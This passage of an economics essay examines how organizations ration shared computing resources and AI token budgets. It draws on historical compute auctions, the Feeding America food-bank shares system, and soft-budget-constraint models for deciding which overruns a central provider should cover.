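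Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, suggest charging real money. They write that virtual currencies can run out for heavy users, accumulate in the accounts of people who hoard or leave, and lose value when each new user arrives with fresh credit. They expect researchers to dislike losing machines to richer colleagues, but note that research grants may already have this effect. Inside a company, charging real money would mean that teams paid for compute from their general budget instead of a separate compute budget. If the finance department covers overruns on that general budget, even a well-designed compute price will not restrain demand.

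### Auctions for shared computers

Internal markets for computing are almost as old as shared computers. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on Harvard's PDP-1 computer. AuYoung and colleagues know of no earlier market of this kind. The price moved with demand, and the organizers could give more important projects better access. Sutherland said the auction avoided the periodic swings in use that often occurred under monthly schemes.

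Few organizations followed. According to Shneidman and colleagues, research on pricing computer time soon faded because the schemes were complicated for what they achieved, a single body controlled most machines, and the users mostly cooperated. Still, *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems (2012)* lists several later systems that used scrip, a currency valid only inside the system, to allocate research equipment.

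Two systems that AuYoung and colleagues built show that the effect of a compute price depends heavily on what users can get without paying. Bellagio auctioned extra processor time on PlanetLab, a network of over 800 machines that researchers at more than 400 sites shared. Every user already received an equal share of each machine free, and winning an auction could at best double or triple that share. Bellagio received 23 bids between February 2005 and that summer, when its operators took it offline.

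Mirage allocated 148 sensor nodes, small devices for experiments with wireless sensors, at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, and researchers had no other way to get them. It received 322 bids from 18 registered projects in its first six months and was still running in 2008. AuYoung and colleagues blame Bellagio's failure mainly on the free machine time. They also say the extra processor time did little for experiments that were short of memory or disk speed, so comparing Bellagio with Mirage doesn't isolate the effect of free capacity. But a centre that charges for new chips and leaves older ones free should expect many units to queue for the old ones.

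Individual Mirage users' bids per node-hour ranged over four orders of magnitude. Unless people badly misjudged or misstated what the nodes were worth to them, a first-come, first-served queue would often have let trivial work delay urgent work. AuYoung and colleagues can't say how much the auction helped, because they don't know what users would have requested under another system.

Some users also learned to exploit the auction's rules. One wanted all 97 nodes of a certain type for four hours, but a rival had bid 1,590 for the same nodes for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per node-hour. The first user bid 130 for only 40 of the nodes, about 0.81 per node-hour, and entered bids of 5 and 1 for the other 57. The software scheduled the highest bids per node-hour first, so the 40-node bid won and left too few nodes for the rival's request. The first user then won the remaining nodes with the two small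 bids, paying an average of 0.35 per node-hour for all 97. An agent that can read past results and submit many bids might find such a strategy sooner than a researcher with a deadline, so a centre that plans to let agents bid should first test the rules against them.

Auctions also make users wait. Mirage ran one every hour, and about a tenth of bids came from users who couldn't wait that long. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* proposes a "buy-it-now" option, which lets users who dislike uncertainty get machines immediately at a higher price. If a unit has a soft budget, however, the centre will pay this premium along with the rest of the bill.

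### Google's market for cluster capacity

Google ran six experimental internal auctions for computing resources over several months in the late 2000s (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009, *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*). Engineering teams received "budget dollars" to trade long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines around the world. They could buy quota from the company and from one another, and sell quota they no longer wanted.

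Each team named the bundles it would accept and the most it would pay. The software then ran a clock auction, which starts at a low price for each resource and raises it wherever requests exceed supply. When no shortage remains, every winner pays the same price per unit of a given resource. In the three-unit example, the units would request 1,800 hours at a starting price of $4, and the price would rise until it reached $6, where requests would fall to 1,200 hours.

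Stokely and colleagues show that the clock auction is sure to end if every participant is purely a buyer or purely a seller, because each buyer has a price at which it drops out. A unit that expects the centre to pay for everything has no such price. With three of these units in the auction, the price would keep rising until someone stopped the auction.

The company set each starting price by multiplying the resource's cost by a weight that depended on how busy the cluster was. Prices started above cost in crowded clusters and at or below cost in underused ones. Most successful bids were for space in underused clusters, and most successful offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quota in clusters with high prices and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, since moving would have meant reworking their software. The company would have struggled to choose the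 right teams to move, because it didn't know what each move would cost.

The moves suggest that budget dollars mattered to at least some teams, since a team with fully covered bills would have had no reason to sell its capacity and rebuild its software elsewhere. But the paper doesn't report how Google set the initial budgets or what happened to a team that ran out. The experiment also tested whether prices can shift demand between clusters. Reducing teams' total use is harder, because a team that moves to an empty cluster can keep all its work.

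Bidders quickly learned to predict prices, helped by a trading page that displayed provisional ones. In the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's stated limit and the final price shrank from 0.9 per cent to 0.09 per cent. The narrower gap is little help in judging whether the hours went to the most valuable work, because a team that bids just above the expected price hides how much more it would have paid.

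Teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions. Stokely and colleagues say that this behaviour led Google to design a more robust budgeting process, meant to encourage thrift and discourage teams from hoarding or overestimating their needs. Trading makes a generous starting quota more valuable, because a team can sell what it doesn't need. If the centre also covers later shortfalls, a team can sell compute it does need and then ask for more. A centre that permits resale therefore has to refuse extra compute to units that have recently sold some.

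### The food banks' shares

The best-documented internal currency is used to allocate food. Feeding America, a charity, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005 it offered each load to the food bank that was furthest below its calculated need. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, explains that Feeding America generally counted a load against a food bank's need even if the food bank refused it. A food bank therefore gained nothing by declining food it didn't want, just as a unit whose compute credits lapse gains nothing by leaving them unused.

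The charity asked 14 people, including the economist Prendergast, to review the system. They replaced it with auctions in a currency called shares. Food banks receive shares according to need and place sealed bids twice a day. Every evening the charity returns the shares spent that day to the food banks, so heavy spending by one doesn't inflate the currency. Food banks can save shares, and small ones can borrow them. The design also included an appeals procedure for unusual events, which could have become a route for bailouts. But many of the safeguards for small food banks fell out of use because nobody needed them.

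The auction prices showed that food banks valued foods very differently, though the old system had treated every pound alike. Using data from 65,000 auctions between 2005 and 2011, Prendergast estimates that food banks would give up 116 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of pasta. Thirty per cent of food banks took more than twice as many pounds as the old system would have given them, and 25 per cent took less than half as many. Food banks with good local donors often saved their shares or spent them on better food, which kept cheaper goods affordable for the others.

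Prendergast puts the efficiency gain at 8.9 per cent of all the food in the distribution system, including food that never went through the auctions. In a separate draft, the economist Samuel Altmann used a model of the bidding to estimate that the change was equivalent to a 17.1 per cent increase in the food the charity allocated. The two percentages refer to different quantities of food, so they conflict less than they seem to. Both depend on a model of what food banks wanted, and Prendergast helped design the system he evaluated. The system has also lasted, which is simpler evidence in its favour. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes the auctions as still running twenty years later, and KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks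 for 3,000 shares.

PlanetLab's users ignored Bellagio, but food banks bid in the auctions even though they get most of their food elsewhere. A food bank's other donors might send plenty of eggs and no pasta, so the auctions offered something it lacked. A compute market can likewise survive alongside free capacity if it sells newer chips or guaranteed hours that the free pool can't provide.

Prendergast thinks the currency works partly because food banks lose little by waiting. Over a million pounds of food arrive each day, and food banks want different things, so one that saves its shares today will probably find something better soon. Compute also arrives daily, but the demand for it may be less varied. PlanetLab's load surged before conference deadlines because so many researchers needed the machines in the same week. Saved credits will buy the least compute when many teams want the newest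 chips before the same product launch.

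## Deciding which overruns should be paid

A team can save its credits for months and then find that the price of compute has doubled in the week it needs them. It may then overrun even though it planned well and its project is one of the best in the organization. A centre that never covers an overrun will stop that project along with the wasteful ones, so it should know how much good work it would lose before it makes its budgets as hard as possible.

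### Good projects that need two grants

In the basic refinancing model, good projects finish after one grant and only poor ones need another, so refusing second grants does no harm once units believe they will be refused. Dewatripont and Maskin later drop this assumption and let capable entrepreneurs choose between a quick project with a moderate profit and a slow one with a high profit. Halfway through, neither a slow good project nor a poor one has earned anything.

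Suppose a slow good project takes two grants of 1 and returns 3.2, so it nets 1.2, compared with 0.8 for a quick one. A poor project that the centre funds twice still loses 0.4. The unit gains 1.5 from finishing a slow good project and 0.5 from finishing a quick one, because the larger result brings it more credit. If the centre pays for every overrun, units with good ideas choose the slow version, and units with poor ideas apply too. If the centre never pays and units believe it, those with good ideas choose the quick version and the others stay away. When a share *g* of ideas are good, paying is better if

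1.2*g* − 0.4(1 − *g*) > 0.8*g*,

which holds when *g* is above one-half.

| Share of ideas that are good | Centre pays for every overrun | Centre pays for none | Centre pays only for slow good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The last column is the most that good rules for exceptions could achieve, and it beats both simple policies by a wide margin.

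These figures assume that the 10,000 hours in a grant would have earned 1 elsewhere. If those hours would have earned 1.2, a quick good project nets 0.6, a slow one nets 0.8, and a refinanced poor one loses 0.8. Covering every overrun is then better only if more than 80 per cent of ideas are good. At 1.4, slow projects no longer net more than quick ones. The case for covering overruns is therefore much weaker when chips are scarce than when some are idle.

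Dewatripont and Maskin find that a credit market can settle into either of two patterns. In the first, lenders are too small to refinance a project alone, so good entrepreneurs choose quick projects. Lenders then do better by staying small, because a large lender would attract many poor slow projects. In the second, lenders are large and good entrepreneurs choose slow projects, whose profits outweigh the losses on poor ones. They suggest that American and British finance resembled the first pattern and German and Japanese finance the second, though they call their model highly stylized.

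A strict centre can therefore misread its records. Its units have stopped proposing slow work, so most of the projects that still overrun are poor or unlucky, and their results seem to justify being strict. The centre could learn more by offering a few two-grant budgets and seeing what its units propose for them.

*Long-Term Contracts, Short-Term Investment and Monitoring* (Von Thadden, 1995) models firms that become short-sighted because they fear that outside investors will end a project early. Long-term contracts may not solve this problem when firms know more than investors do. A centre that offers two grants at the start to anyone who asks faces the same difficulty, because units with poor projects will also ask.

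Von Thadden shows that investors can overcome the bias by monitoring the firm, although monitoring has its own incentive problems. But experts who can repair a failing run also make refinancing it more tempting, as in the earlier model. To tell slow projects from poor ones, a centre needs people who measure progress, and it may be better to have different people rescue projects.

### Screening harder at the start

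A hard budget constraint also has an advantage for research. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu applied the refinancing model to innovation in the 1990s and argued that an authority that can't stop projects later has to screen them more strictly at the start, and so rejects some good ones by mistake.

In the basic model, where all good projects are quick, if 40 per cent of ideas are good, a centre that covers every overrun and does no screening nets 0.08 per idea. If it hires reviewers who catch four-fifths of the poor projects but also reject a quarter of the good ones, it nets 0.19. The reviewers are worth having, but the centre would net 0.32 and lose no good projects if units believed it would refuse to cover overruns.

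Reviewers probably make more mistakes when an idea is new, because they have fewer earlier projects to compare it with. A laboratory that can end a project after one grant can take a chance on ideas that its reviewers doubt. It loses this freedom if every project it starts is sure to be finished, so a research centre that covers all overruns out of generosity may fund more cautious work.

### Is overspending easier to recover from than falling behind?

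At the end of October, Joe Mohen and Robert B. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, told *Fortune* readers not to ration their employees' AI use. They argued that a company can recover the next quarter from overspending but can't recover from being left behind. Mohen is chairman of Neocortex Robotics and Cohen is chief executive of AI Economics.

Their evidence comes from their own businesses. An agency quoted $60,000 for a website, and three employees who had never built one produced it in three days with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. They also asked AI to reformat slides about a company they wanted to buy. The AI did so, but also found several material errors and suggested cutting their offer by 40 per cent. They checked its reasoning and lowered the bid. They want managers to stop counting tokens per employee and instead compare what a finished piece of work costs with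 and without AI.

A few successes can't show what AI spending returns on average. More importantly, the website example supports setting a bigger budget in advance. Anyone who knew the two prices would have approved a few hundred dollars beforehand, and there would have been no overrun to cover.

The GPU example shows the difference between raising a unit's budget and covering every overrun. Suppose that each hour a unit uses also gives the company an advantage over its competitors worth $2. At a price of $6 an hour, the best amount of compute for the unit to use rises from 400 hours to 600, and the centre can raise the unit's budget to match. If the centre covers every overrun instead, the unit will run for 1,200 hours. The last 600 hours cost $3,600 and are worth $1,800, including the competitive advantage.

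Overspending is also harder to recover from than Mohen and Cohen suggest. A company that spends too much in March can spend less in April, but a centre with a fixed stock of chips can't give back the hours that one unit took from another. If the other unit missed a deadline as a result, it has also fallen behind. Units will also remember that the centre covered the overrun, and it may have to refuse overruns for several quarters before they stop expecting this.

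How much a company loses by waiting depends partly on future prices. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* says both sides expect today's low prices to end. Supporters of caps want to learn discipline before then, and opponents want to experiment while it's cheap. But prices have recently fallen. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites data from the expense-management company Ramp showing that businesses' AI spending has slowed while their token use has kept growing. Ramp's economist attributes this mostly to competition between the big model companies. If that continues, the tokens for postponed work will cost less, though a competitor may have finished the work first.

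The slides are better evidence for covering overruns after the fact, because nobody had foreseen what the AI would find. If the budget had run out halfway through the check, a few extra hours could have been very valuable. A shared reserve provides for such surprises with fewer hours than raising every unit's budget would. Suppose each of the nine units in the earlier example has a one-in-ten chance each month of needing 3,000 extra hours for a good reason. Adding 3,000 hours to every budget would take 27,000 hours. The centre's 10,000-hour reserve covers three such needs, and if they arise independently, more than three occur in fewer than 1 per cent of months.

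The reserve stops working if units learn to rely on it. If each unit claims extra hours half the time, more than three claims arrive in about 75 per cent of months. Shared deadlines would also cause shortfalls, even if every claim were honest.

### Terms for an exception

The centre should decide what counts as an exception before anyone has overrun, when it doesn't yet know which unit will benefit. It can also list uses it will never pay extra for. According to IT Brew, Ramp bars its staff from using the most advanced models for certain tasks that run overnight in a loop, such as preparing a daily news briefing. A team that breaks a rule like this has no claim on the reserve, even if it found the briefing useful.

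The terms should limit the total that the centre pays as well as each payment. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes how his account automatically bought $5 of credit whenever it ran out. While he was travelling, his coding agent got into a loop and kept reviewing the same data. On some days the account bought credit more than 20 times. The bill came to almost $500, which is nearly a hundred payments made without anyone deciding to make them.

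Many organizations seem to lack even basic terms. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents is to make their costs predictable* (2026) reports a survey of people who manage technology spending, in which 97 per cent of organizations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. Only 46 per cent had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person steps in, and 32 per cent had software to stop an agent that kept repeating itself. Cognizant is a consultancy with an interest in making the problem look large. But if loops are common, a centre should install software to stop them before it starts hearing claims, or its reviewers will spend their time on overruns that a retry limit would have prevented.

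#### Evidence from outside the unit

A unit that wants more compute will usually say that its project is nearly finished. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, an article on advertising, Evgeny Popov imagines an agent that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of advertisements. The first usable sales figures take 48 hours, by which time the agent has committed $48,000. He proposes a separate "risk budget" that limits how much the agent may spend on an untested change. With a risk budget of $12,000, for example, the agent would stop after 12 hours and wait for the figures.

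Both sides agree on the evidence before the spending starts, and the agent's confidence in its own work doesn't count as evidence. If the evidence is late, the agent pauses. It can't reset the limit by moving the spending to another channel or agent. Popov adds that the waiting time should suit the goal, so that work expected to take months to produce results isn't judged after two days. For slow projects, early evidence might be results on a held-out test or a successful small-scale run, measured by people outside the unit.

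A review can deter poor projects even if its evidence is imperfect. In the refinancing model, a unit with a poor project does not propose it if the review would pass fewer than half of such projects. Mistakes about good projects do more damage. If the review wrongly stops a slow good project, the centre loses 0.7 instead of gaining 1.2 by finishing it. If 60 per cent of ideas are good, the review does better than refinancing every slow project only if it passes at least 86 per cent of the slow good ones. Reviewers should therefore pass projects when in doubt, provided that most units with poor projects know that their projects are poor.

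The review also has a commitment problem. Once it has deterred poor projects, most of the projects that fail it are good ones that were misjudged. The centre will then be tempted to overrule the review, and if it does so regularly, poor projects will return.

#### A charge for the extra hours

The centre can also pay for the overrun and deduct more than the cost from the unit's next budget. Suppose this surcharge lowers the unit's payoff by 0.7. Finishing a poor project then leaves the unit 0.2 worse off than if it had never applied, so it doesn't apply. A slow good project still gives the unit 0.8, more than the 0.5 from a quick one. In this example, any surcharge between 0.5 and 1 deters the poor project but not the slow good one, without the centre having to judge either.

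A surcharge is also a more credible threat than a refusal, because the centre gains 0.6 by funding a poor project again and can do so while still collecting the surcharge. It will be tempted to waive the surcharge the next quarter, when the deduction leaves the unit short of compute and the unit asks for relief. The centre also can't observe how much a unit values finishing, so it would have to guess the right surcharge at first and see which projects disappear. An agent that ends with its task has no next budget, so the surcharge has to be deducted from the budget of whoever started it.

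Accenture, a consultancy, may have moved towards charging for extra use. Mohen and Cohen cite a 404 Media report that, from October, the company paid centrally for $29 of Claude use per employee each month and charged anything above that to a project. Accenture denies having put a firm limit on employees' access to AI tools. If a project has a hard budget, charging it for extra use gives its manager a reason to ask whether that use was worthwhile.

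#### Who decides

Some advertising agencies have simple procedures for exceptions. Digiday reports that at Brainlabs, employees who reach their limit show their work and output to their department head. At PMG, employees who reach the limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using different models. Both procedures at least make somebody look at the work. But a department head who promised the result to a client has a reason to approve the overrun, and if PMG usually responds with a larger budget, employees will learn to reach the limit to get one.

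The reviewer should have no stake in the project but should have to give something up to approve a claim, as should anyone who can raise a limit. The person in charge of the queue of new projects would be a good choice.

The reviewer also needs time to read the claims. According to Mohen and Cohen, Accenture wrote that hundreds of requests to lift individual limits arrived each day in some of its environments. The centre could handle small overruns with the surcharge and send only large ones to a reviewer.

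### What other rules require the centre to know

Insurers, central banks and economists have their own answers to the question of whom to rescue. Each requires different information.

| Rule | What the centre pays for | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Losses from listed causes | What caused the overrun, and how often that cause occurs |
| Bagehot's rule | Work that is worth its whole cost | What the finished work will be worth |
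| Unpredictable rescue | Overruns picked at random | What chance of rescue units expect |
| Grant with a capped rescue | Overruns up to a cap that depends on need | How needs vary, and how much units value grants and rescues |

Insurance requires the least information about the project. If a hardware fault strikes one unit in twenty each quarter and destroys 3,000 hours of work, the centre can collect 150 hours from every unit each quarter and use them to replace the loss. Insurance suits faults much better than research that takes longer than expected, because machine logs usually show whether a fault occurred but can't show whether an overrun came from a careless forecast or a difficult problem. The centre should also let the unit spend the replacement hours on other work, because a project that was already failing before the fault may not be worth rerunning.

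In *Lombard Street* (1873), his book on the London money market, Walter Bagehot argued that the Bank of England should lend freely in a panic, at a high rate of interest and against good security. Later writers summarized this rule as lending only to the solvent. Applied to compute, it would require the centre to compare a project's return with its whole cost, including the hours already used. A slow good project passes because it returns 3.2 on a cost of 2, but a poor one returns only 1.6 and fails.

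Counting hours already used is normally a mistake, and here too it costs the centre money at the time. The rule is useful only because units expect the centre to follow it. It also needs an exemption for faults, or a project that returned 1.8 would fail after losing a whole grant to a broken machine. Banks can rely partly on the value of the collateral instead of judging the borrower, but a half-trained model has no market price, so the centre has to estimate what the finished model will be worth.

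A centre could instead leave units unsure whether it will rescue them, a policy that central bankers call constructive ambiguity. Units with poor projects stay away if they think their chance of rescue is below one-half. But a unit gains 1.5 from finishing a slow good project and loses 0.5 if the centre stops it, so it prefers the slow project to a quick one only if the chance of rescue is at least one-half. No single probability deters poor projects while keeping slow good ones, because a random draw treats them alike. The policy may also become predictable, because the centre will tend to rescue its most important units every time, and anyone who can read the log of past decisions can work out the odds.

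Guo (2025), in *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints*, combines a grant that a province sets before the year begins with a cap on what it will pay if a municipality later runs short. Each municipality knows its own need, θ, and the province doesn't. When each further dollar of rescue costs the province more than the last, the best cap is

*b* = ((γω/λ)*h*(θ) − α) / κ,

held between zero and a legal maximum. Here α is the cost of the first dollar of rescue and κ is how fast that cost rises. A dollar of advance grant costs the province γ, and the municipality puts weight λ on grants and ω on rescues. The hazard rate *h*(θ) measures how common a need of θ is among municipalities that need at least that much. The province should rescue nobody if α is at least as large as the highest value that (γω/λ)*h*(θ) can take.

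With the numbers in Guo's simulation, the cap for a municipality with need θ is 1.6θ − 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8. A municipality with a need below 0.125 gets no rescue, and one with a need of 0.4 can get up to 0.44. If the province can't commit and decides after seeing the shortfall, the cap for a need of 0.4 rises to about 0.51.

A province that decides how much to pay after an overrun also tends to pay more when the shortfall is larger. If it gives equal weight to unmet need and the rising cost of rescue, it covers half of each extra dollar of shortfall, which encourages larger overruns. Guo therefore considers payments in fixed steps, so that a slightly larger overrun usually brings no more help.

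Steps create a new problem at their edges, which Guo treats as negligible. Suppose the centre pays 1,000 hours for any overrun it measures at more than 1,000 hours, and its measurement error is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 hours too low to 500 hours too high. For a unit near the threshold, one more hour of overrun raises the chance of payment by a thousandth. This raises the expected payment by one hour, which fully covers the extra hour. Smaller steps reduce the jump at each edge, but many small steps come close to paying a share of every hour.

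The model would also be awkward for teams, because a municipality's advance grant generally falls to zero where it can expect a rescue, and few teams could plan a quarter's work around a rescue alone. Guo does not test the model on real municipalities and uses the simulation only to check the formulas. To use the model, a centre would have to estimate how needs vary among its units. Its records of past overruns are the obvious source, but if budgets were soft at the time, those records reflect what units asked for when they expected the centre to cover the overrun, which may be more than they needed.
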